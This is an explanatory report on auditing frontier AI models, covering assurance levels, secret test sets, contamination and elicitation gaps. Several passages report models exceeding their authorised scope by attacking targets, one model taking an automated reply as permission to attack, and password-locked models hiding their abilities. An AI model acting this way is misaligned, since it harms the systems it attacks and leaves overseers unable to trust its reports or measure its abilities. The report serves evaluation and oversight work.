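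A black-box test of the finished product would probably have missed the difference between the models, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. If those safeguards stopped 99 percent of the attacks that the model would otherwise complete, Astra's rate would fall to about 0.3 percent, and an auditor would have about an 87 percent chance of seeing no attacks in 48 runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be about 97 percent. The auditor could truthfully report that the product looked safe in both cases without learning that the newer model was more than four times as likely to attack when its filters were off. That difference would matter if someone stole the parameters, or if the company ran the model internally with weaker filters.

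An auditor without the reasoning text would also have misread some of the runs. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An auditor who saw only the outputs could mistake this for a misunderstanding.

OpenAI's tests of the same two models had a different result. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its system card. Both findings may be correct, because ordinary coding work and a hacking challenge create different incentives for a model to misbehave. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.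 An auditor who had only the company's figures would have concluded that Astra, the newer model, was safer.

AISI ran its test with the classifiers off, so the test can't show how well they work. An auditor would need to run the same challenges with them on to find out.

A later test led to a public disagreement over this distinction. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That result implies a success rate of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini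 beş saatte*. The reply is a fair description of the product, but it doesn't contradict AISI's finding about what the model can do.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several qualifications to AISI's result, including that nobody was defending the network and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also says the results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. Grey-box access was enough to refute the claim that the model can't break into such a network, but it would have established much less if every attempt had failed.

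### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access with time, methods and independence in four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Reliance on the company's word | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several checkpoints through an API, classifiers on or off, reasoning text, output probabilities, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed training runs; deliberate concealment | Heavy | $300,000 to $600,000 |
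| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, compute records, some training data, staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | Moderate: the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, any process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Low | Several million dollars a year |
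| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Very low | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the access at AAL-1 black-box, though it includes reasoning text, output probabilities and control over the classifiers. Casper and colleagues would call this grey-box. AISI's Astra test relied on two of these three kinds of access, so even the lowest level can let an auditor find problems that a customer's account would not reveal. Because the labels vary so much, an audit report should list exactly what the auditor received, as Casper and colleagues also recommend.

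For the claim about the novice, an auditor at AAL-1 could say that several weeks of testing found no serious help. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations, test the model with every safeguard removed, and check that the deployed model is the one tested. Establishing that the model was not trained on the test would require AAL-3, because an auditor at AAL-2 sees only part of the training data.

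The levels also address what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A developer might have a well-protected public chatbot and a more permissive version for a single customer. An auditor with full white-box access to the chatbot would learn nothing about the other version, so deeper access to one model can't replace broader access to the company.

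In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

A developer may also refuse to give the access needed to verify a claim. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference if the developer can't adequately justify the refusal, and they cite financial auditing standards as a precedent. If a developer lets an auditor test its chatbot on virology but won't supply a version without the classifier, the auditor can still report on the chatbot. However, the auditor should not endorse the claim that the model can't help a novice, and should tell readers that the developer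 refused access.

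## Test sets the auditor keeps secret

An auditor with deep access to a model can still get a meaningless score if the model was trained on the test questions. Auditors usually guard against this with a *secret test set*, questions and answers that the auditor holds and the developer has not seen. Keeping the set secret is hard because many people, including the developer's staff, have to handle the questions.

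### What secrecy protects against

The simplest danger is that a developer trains its model on the test questions. Developers long used GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, to compare language models. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote a similar set, called GSM1k, and kept it private. They matched the two sets on measures such as the share of problems people could solve and the number of steps in the solutions. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The scores of the leading models of the time dropped very little.

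Newer tests have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix faults in real software. OpenAI audited it and reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training.

A developer can also tune a model towards a test without seeing any of the secret questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, explains how in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the published ones, has it solve them, checks the solutions by computer, trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats this, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that this happened to the first two versions of its test, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles are grids of numbers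 that stand for colours, and the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen any private puzzle, because the published puzzles use the same colours.

Contestants in the foundation's competition use the method openly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team relied heavily on synthetic data and scored 24 percent on a private test set.

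Keeping test puzzles secret gives little protection against training on similar ones, so the foundation makes its private puzzles different in kind from the public ones. In an early trial, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one. On another game, it scored 0 percent with and without a harness.

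Memorising test questions normally raises a model's score, but a developer that knows the questions in a dangerous-capability test could also use them to lower it. The developer could train the model to forget the 300 facts that a virology test covers, or to refuse questions about them, without changing the rest of its virology knowledge. The score would fall, but the model would give a novice as much help as before with any other virology question.

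### Writing and checking the questions

The people who write a test's questions are the first who can leak them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, depends on dozens of outside mathematicians, who signed non-disclosure agreements. A question writer can still accidentally leak a problem by pasting a draft into a chatbot to check whether it is hard enough, which sends the draft to the chatbot's developer. An auditor can prevent this by giving question writers a model that runs on the auditor's own computers.

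A new question can also have an answer that is already published. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, but Epoch's preliminary analysis in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found that the model had used a 2011 paper to skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Auditors who write laboratory questions would probably have this problem more often, because published protocols cover so much of the field.

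Checking the questions for errors exposes them to more people, and increasingly to AI models. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that it was using AI to help review the whole set. Such a review is useful, but a reviewer who uses a commercial model has to send it the questions and usually the answers too, whereas an ordinary test run sends only the questions.

### Running the test on the developer's servers

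The largest leak is hard to avoid because an auditor testing a model through an API has to send the questions to the developer's computers. The auditor can keep the answers secret, but the developer can hire experts to answer the questions.

ARC Prize manages this risk by dividing its puzzles into three sets. The numbers are for ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles are small games without instructions.

| Set | Games | Who can see them | Use |
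|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Demonstration; never counts towards an official score |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and the servers of each developer whose model it tests | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private | 55 | A very small number of trusted partners | The prize competition |

ARC Prize calls the set "semi-private" because it accepts that the set may leak slowly. Its main defence is a *zero data retention* agreement, in which the developer promises not to keep the prompts or the model's replies. This promise may be hardest to get before a model's release, when an auditor needs it most. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that OpenAI offers outside evaluators zero retention before release on request, if it is technically feasible. In the companies'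 own answers, which the institute published in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company wrote that it would ask evaluators whether it could keep the records.

An auditor normally can't see whether the developer keeps this promise, so it counts as a written representation. An auditor with enough access could test it like any other control, for example by sending a harmless, unusual sentence through the API and later searching the developer's logs for it.

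Some developers have stopped promising zero data retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for most customers with zero retention contracts. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that ARC Prize then declined to run its official test on Claude Fable 5 and that other evaluators withheld their private questions.

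The rule is especially awkward for auditors who test for dangerous capabilities, because their most sensitive questions are the most likely to reach the developer's staff. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, and the company deletes them after 30 days. But when its automated systems flag a conversation as potentially harmful, approved reviewers may read it, and Anthropic may keep it for longer. A virology test consists of the kind of questions these systems are designed to flag, and an auditor who tries each one a hundred ways looks like the attacker in Anthropic's example.

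Anthropic later announced that companies with zero retention contracts could keep the 30 days of data on servers they choose, and that eligible customers could use Fable 5 without retention in the meantime. OpenAI plans a system that would scan for misuse without its staff seeing the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, in *The Batch*, points out that a company's software may still be able to read data its employees can't see. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Letting only software read the data is still an improvement for a test set, because a program that scans for cyberattacks doesn't have to copy the questions into a training set.

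The safest remedy is to keep the questions off the developer's computers. This is simple if the developer has published the model's parameters. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security". Epoch first confirmed on public tests that the model did equally well there as on DeepSeek's own service. But the connection failed so often that Epoch settled for a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers, which made the score less precise. ARC Prize runs its private set without internet access, so it can't test GPT or Claude models on that set.

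If a model's parameters are secret, the auditor and the developer could use a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions, and each checks a signed statement from the chip that identifies the program it is running. The enclave releases only the score. Anthropic and AISI have tried protected evaluations only on small systems, so an auditor of a leading model can't yet rely on this method.

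Web search can also leak secret questions, because a model may type part of a problem into a search engine. ARC Prize bans web search during its tests for this reason. Epoch allows it in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of several models, because it considers looking up papers a legitimate part of mathematics. Both choices are reasonable, but Epoch's risks exposing parts of its secret problems.

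### Scoring and retiring

A developer can learn from a secret test's scores without seeing its questions. If an auditor scores ten variants of a model and gives the developer all ten results, the developer can pick the luckiest variant. Results for each question are worse, because they show the developer exactly which topics to work on.

ARC Prize tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback. In its 2025 competition, the public standings during the contest came from a semi-private set of questions, and the final ranking came from a private set. A contestant who had tuned a program to the standings would have gained little from it. An auditor can do the same by keeping a quarter of the questions out of every early round and using them once, on the version the developer intends to release.

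Auditors eventually have to replace every secret test set, either because too many people have seen it or because models have become too good for it. ARC Prize replaces its test roughly once a year. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's standard harness. The rise needn't mean that anything leaked, but replacing the test every year may soon be too slow.

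### Comparing public and private scores

If a model has memorised a public test, it should do worse on a private test of the same difficulty. Suppose it scores 85 percent on 200 public questions and 75 percent on 200 private ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.040, or 4 points.

The 10-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors. If the model's true accuracy were the same on both sets, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 1.2 percent of the time. Shorter tests often can't detect a gap of this size.

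| Questions in each set | Standard error of the gap | z for a gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.9 points | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| 200 | 4.0 points | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 5.6 |

A z of 2.5 means the gap is unlikely to be luck, but the private questions could be harder. To check this, the auditor needs a *reference model* that can't have seen either set, such as one that finished training before anyone published the public questions. Suppose the reference model scores 70 percent on the public set and 64 on the private one. Then about 6 points of the original 10-point gap probably reflect difficulty, leaving 4 for exposure. The reference scores have errors too, so the standard error of those 4 points is about 6 and z is about 0.7, which is too low to be evidence of exposure.

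If the reference model scores 70 on both sets, all 10 points of the gap remain, but z is still only about 1.7. The true z is probably somewhat higher, because the formula ignores that both models answer the same questions. Using several reference models helps, as do longer tests. A reference model must also be reasonably capable, since scores of 2 percent on both sets don't show whether one set is harder than the other.

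Human results can also serve as a reference. ARC Prize tried each ARC-AGI-3 game on ten members of the public and calibrated the previous version with more than 400. But a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for models, so human results don't establish a test's difficulty for models.

When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it accepts the score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is very strict, because each set would need about 2,200 puzzles, far more than ARC-AGI-2 has, for differences due to chance alone to stay within it 95 percent of the time at scores near 50 percent. ARC Prize's testing policy also describes ARC-AGI-3's public games as harder than the semi-private ones, whereas its April 2026 paper calls the public set "materially easier". An auditor would have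 to resolve this contradiction before interpreting a gap between the two scores.

Making private questions different in kind from public ones protects against training on lookalike questions, but it also spoils the comparison between public and private scores. A lower private score could then mean that the model had memorised the public questions, or just that the private ones were unfamiliar.

A shrinking gap between the public and private scores can be a bad sign. If the scores were 85 and 75 last year and are 86 and 85 now, the developer may have stopped training on the public questions, or the private ones may have leaked. ARC Prize watches for this. The auditor could find out which happened by testing the model on new questions that nobody else has seen.

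A different organisation's secret test offers another check. The researcher Guanghan Ning has a private set of puzzle games called Witness. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Claude Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who helped to create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

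### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a supposedly secret test concerns FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the test, but Epoch's contract barred it from saying so without OpenAI's permission. Epoch got permission around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had set a record on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was the sponsor.

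In January 2025, a LessWrong forum thread, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted Epoch should have pushed harder to be open. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and a LessWrong commenter urged Epoch to get that in writing. An auditor would rank a verbal promise below a written one, but neither shows what went into the training data.

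Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the solutions. For a further check, Epoch was finalising a *holdout* of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the holdout wouldn't test models on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection was reasonable, since a company with the questions can solve them itself or train on similar ones. Withholding the solutions still makes cheating slower and more expensive.

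For Tier 4, a later group of still harder problems, Epoch withheld the holdout questions too. When it tested GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, it could compare the model's results on the holdout with its results on the rest.

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems with solutions OpenAI has | Problems held out | GPT-5.4 Pro where OpenAI has solutions | GPT-5.4 Pro on the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 52 percent | 42 percent |
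| Tier 4 | 28 | 20 | 25 percent | 55 percent |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3 the model did better on the problems OpenAI had seen, as it would if exposure had helped. But the holdout has only 53 problems, so the gap's standard error is about 7.5 points, and a gap of 10 points is weak evidence that exposure helped. In Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. An exact calculation gives a probability of about 7 percent that luck would produce a split this uneven. The simple formula gives a z of about 2.2, which would be significant, but it is unreliable for such small numbers.

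An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had a similar result, solving 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI has access to and 10 of the 20 in the holdout. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* summarises this as "no evidence of over-fitting". That summary is correct, but the result isn't strong evidence against exposure either. The most likely explanation for both results is that the held-out problems are easier for these models. If they are easier by 30 points, OpenAI's access could have raised its score on the other problems by 10 points without anyone noticing. Models from other companies would be a good comparison, because only OpenAI has access. If they also score 30 points higher on the holdout, the difference is due to difficulty.

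Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro manually on the ChatGPT website after the API kept timing out. The held-out questions therefore passed through OpenAI's servers, and a later model's score on them depends on what data OpenAI kept from those runs.

### Faults in outside tests

An independent test can still contain errors even if its problems stay secret. Epoch reviewed FrontierMath and flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the corrected version, released on 12 June 2026 and described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch addressed errors in 42 percent of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

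OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, about 82, had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the rate across the full set is probably lower, but those 82 alone make up 16 percent of it. Removing such flaws helps OpenAI's models, but the problems are public, so anyone can check the finding.

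Errors in an answer key usually make a model look weaker than it is. If a third of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that knows 60 percent of the true answers will score only about 40 percent. This matters more on an auditor's virology test than on a leaderboard, because a low score could put a dangerous model below the threshold for stricter safeguards. Before using a new test, the auditor should have a second expert answer every question without seeing the key, then investigate each disagreement.

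Testers also tend to find errors when a strong model's answers draw attention to them. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found errors in the grading program for one Tier 4 problem and in the wording of another. It regraded older answers to the first problem. For the second, it reran only the models that had scored above 10 percent, which saved money but gave no credit to any lower-scoring model that could have solved the corrected problem.

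### What secrecy costs

Outsiders could not have found most of FrontierMath's errors, because Epoch has published only 12 of the problems. The correction came about 19 months after the first announcement, and until then readers had to trust scores from a set with errors in 42 percent of its problems. Epoch deserves credit for finding and publishing the errors, since a less careful tester could have kept quiet without anyone knowing.

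Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and audit criteria to be protected against gaming. A secret test protects against gaming but makes the audit less transparent and harder to reproduce. The developer also can't dispute a question it thinks is faulty without seeing it, and once it has, the auditor can't use that question again.

An auditor can reduce the drawbacks of a secret test set by publishing a few sample questions, giving the whole set to a second auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and replacing any question it has to show the developer. It can also publish a hash of the set on the day of the test, then publish the questions when it retires them. Anyone could then use the hash to confirm that the auditor hadn't changed the questions, and mark the answers again. An outside panel of academics reviews ARC Prize's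 methods and security, but not individual results. ARC Prize's published rules help a little more, since readers can compare them with what it does. For example, the rules cap the cost of a test run at $10,000, but the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent cost about $26,000.

Epoch has also tried using problems that have no answer key. Its *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a computer can verify a proposed solution. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them, and anyone can check a solution. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems when Epoch tested it. The method works only where a computer can verify the answer, so it wouldn't suit most questions about laboratory work. A dangerous-capability test may also have to stay secret after auditors stop using it, because the questions and answers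 could help the novice.

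## Whether an auditor's tests beat the developer's

An outside auditor may get a lower score from a model than the developer would, even on a secret, error-free virology test that is new to everyone at the developer. Auditing standards treat the auditor's result as more reliable, but the developer's staff have months, thousands of chips and the ability to fine-tune the model, while an outsider may have three weeks and an API.

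The ranking guards against biased sources. But a capability test can also go wrong because the tester fails to bring out the model's full ability, and the tester's independence doesn't prevent that.

### A score as a lower bound

If a model solves a problem without having memorised the answer or cheated, it can solve that problem. If it fails, the problem may be too hard for it, or the tester may have used a poor prompt. Leaving inflated scores aside, then, a score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Let *C* be the ceiling, the highest score that a realistic effort could get out of the model. A tester's score is

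*S* = *C* − *g*,

where *g* is the *elicitation gap*, which is never less than zero. Suppose the model counts as dangerous at or above a threshold *T*. A score of *T* or more shows that the model is dangerous, however large the gap. A score below *T* shows that the model is below the threshold only if *g* is smaller than *T* − *S*.

Suppose the ceiling is 70 percent. The developer gets the model to 65, and an outsider with three weeks gets it to 45.

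| Danger threshold | Developer's finding (65) | Outsider's finding (45) | Truth (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| 50 | Dangerous | Below threshold, wrongly | Dangerous |
| 68 | Below threshold, wrongly | Below threshold, wrongly | Dangerous |
| 80 | Below threshold | Below threshold | Below threshold |

With a threshold of 50, the outsider reaches the wrong conclusion even though it ran and marked its test correctly, and so would an auditor who preferred the outsider's score just because it was independent. The auditor should use the higher of two valid scores. Averaging them gives 55, which is on the correct side of the threshold here only by luck.

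When either party's test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, the result is strong evidence because the auditor can read the transcripts to confirm that the answers are correct and the model didn't cheat. Luck can still inflate a score, so a result one point over the threshold on a short test needs a rerun. When a test doesn't find the capability, the auditor has no equivalent check and can only ask how many attempts the testers made, who wrote the prompts, and whether anyone tried extra training.

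*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that the most harmful behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst case. It lists ways to get closer to the worst case, such as testing a version of the model without refusal training, giving the model tools, and making small changes to its parameters or activations.

The ceiling also depends on who might misuse the model. A novice with a chatbot subscription will get less out of a model than a state laboratory with a fine-tuning budget. Stelling and colleagues assessed a company that promises in its safety policy to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to avoid "underestimating model capabilities". The company did not show that this would match real attackers' efforts, so a reader can't tell which ceiling its tests are meant to approach.

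### When the developer wants a low score

The developer's knowledge of its model helps the auditor only if the developer uses it. In the example, the developer reported a score of 65 even though it would have to add safeguards as a result. If it had instead used its standard prompt, given the model one attempt per question and reported 40, the outsider's 45 would have been the higher score. But 45 is still below the threshold of 50, so the model would have passed without anyone lying.

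Incentives also affect how far an auditor can generalise from cases where the developer did better. OpenAI staff were "puzzled" by a low official score on a puzzle benchmark, and the company found a way to triple it. They would probably be less puzzled by a low score on a pathogen test, and so less likely to look for a way to raise it.

An auditor can compare how much effort a developer put into testing useful capabilities and dangerous ones. If the records show 40 prompt variants and three weeks of harness work on a coding benchmark, but only one prompt on the virology test, the virology score probably falls further below what the model can do. The auditor can then ask the team that tuned the coding harness to spend a few days on the virology test, and should also ask for the highest score anyone at the company got on it, including in informal runs.

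### Studies of the elicitation gap

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much elicitation matters. To compare improvements on different benchmarks, it converted each one into a *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a new prompting method raises a model's score from 60 to 70. If a model without the method would need five times as much training compute as the original to score 70, the gain is 5.

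| Technique | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1 percent |
| WebGPT | Training to use a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01 percent |
| Chain of thought | A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None |
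| Verification | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05 percent |

Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. They estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1 percent would be $500,000 and 0.01 percent would be $5,000. An outside evaluator, or an attacker with the parameters, could afford either.

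Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other papers rather than running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Some of the techniques, such as reasoning step by step, are now standard in commercial models, so they wouldn't add the same gain today. But people keep finding techniques like these after a model's release, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a *safety buffer*, which means triggering protective measures below the dangerous level of capability. If testers usually underestimate a model's score by up to 15 points, a company with a danger threshold of 50 could act at 35. The drawback is that a model with a true ceiling of 40 would get safeguards it doesn't need.

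Researchers normally don't know the best a model can do, so they can't tell how much of its ability a test missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got round this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with how well the model did when given the password.

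Fine-tuning on correct examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each example contains less information. The method was less reliable in two situations:

- The examples came from a weaker model. The locked model then did better than the model that wrote the examples but worse than its own best. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 used examples from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions from those tests.
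- No good examples existed, and the researchers could only reward correct attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. This often worked, but it did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so bad that it seldom produced a correct one to reward.

For the claim about the novice, these results suggest that a few full answers written by one virologist could make up for much of an outsider's ignorance of the model, as long as the outsider can fine-tune it. They also suggest that elicitation will become less reliable for tasks that no human can do well enough to demonstrate. The researchers caution that a real model might hide its abilities in more complicated ways than a password lock does. In a small-scale test, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

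More recent work has found large gaps without any deliberate hiding. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the same model passed between about 20 and 80 percent of 89 computer tasks, depending on the harness. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. The paper concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration.

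### Two harnesses for one model

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, is the clearest recent case of a harness determining a score. ARC Prize tests every company's model with the same minimal harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games with this harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that they read the attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The staff changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning between moves and replaced old history with a summary, which is called compaction.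 On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses the context management OpenAI designed. The percentages in the table are scores on the semi-private games. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

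| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent ($26,098) | 98.6 percent ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8 percent ($40,705) | 99.9 percent ($18,817) |
| Low | 17.5 percent ($38,166) | 98.0 percent ($21,298) |
| None | 35.2 percent ($49,791) | 96.7 percent ($23,457) |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort under OpenAI's context management than with maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness. The standard harness therefore seems to have measured how well the model performs after losing its memory, as well as how well it solves puzzles.

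Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the like-for-like result is Astra's 62.7 percent against Sol's 7.8. An auditor who wants to know whether Astra can solve these games should use 99.9, because the lower score only shows what it can do without its usual memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9 circulated widely beside Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The site had also published that comparison.

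An outsider with enough skill and effort can evidently find most of what a model can do, even though the developers' knowledge of which settings suited their model looks like a good argument for trusting them. The Next Web also reports that Nvidia, which didn't train Claude, built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. Clearing every level isn't a perfect score, which also depends on how few moves the model makes.

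### Who scored higher

Published cases in which a developer and an outside body measured the same ability are rare, and none is a perfectly controlled comparison. In two of the tests in the table, the outside body ran both set-ups, one of which the developer had designed.

| Model and ability | Developer's result or set-up | Outside body's result or set-up | Higher | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
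| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 38.3 percent, OpenAI's settings | 13.3 percent, ARC Prize's harness | Developer | OpenAI's settings keep the model's reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games | 99.9 percent, OpenAI's context management; ARC Prize ran it | 62.7 percent, ARC Prize's harness | Developer's set-up | The same |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, time horizon | Under 1 hour, OpenAI's Codex harness; METR ran it | About 2 hours 42 minutes, METR's harness | Outside set-up | Probably a harness better suited to the tasks; the two sets of tasks also differed |
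| GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeding its authorised scope | 48 percent of cases | 6.3 percent of runs, AISI | Developer | AISI counted only completed supply-chain attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra, exceeding its authorised scope | 0 percent of cases | 29.2 percent of runs, AISI | Outside | Different situations, and perhaps training that resembled OpenAI's test |
| Claude Mythos Preview, cyberattacks | Anthropic described it as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system | AISI: completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts | No common measure | Both found a serious ability |

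The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max result shows that a developer's own harness doesn't always get the best performance from its model. Codex is a product, and OpenAI presumably designs it to be quick and affordable for customers, while METR was trying to find the longest task the model could do.

The two rows on exceeding authorised scope are harder to explain, because OpenAI and AISI disagree about which model is worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, informed by the attack on Hugging Face, that checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and Astra never did. AISI found that Astra attacked far more often than Sol. A stricter definition of misbehaviour could explain why AISI's figure for Sol is lower than OpenAI's, but not why AISI's figure for Astra is higher.

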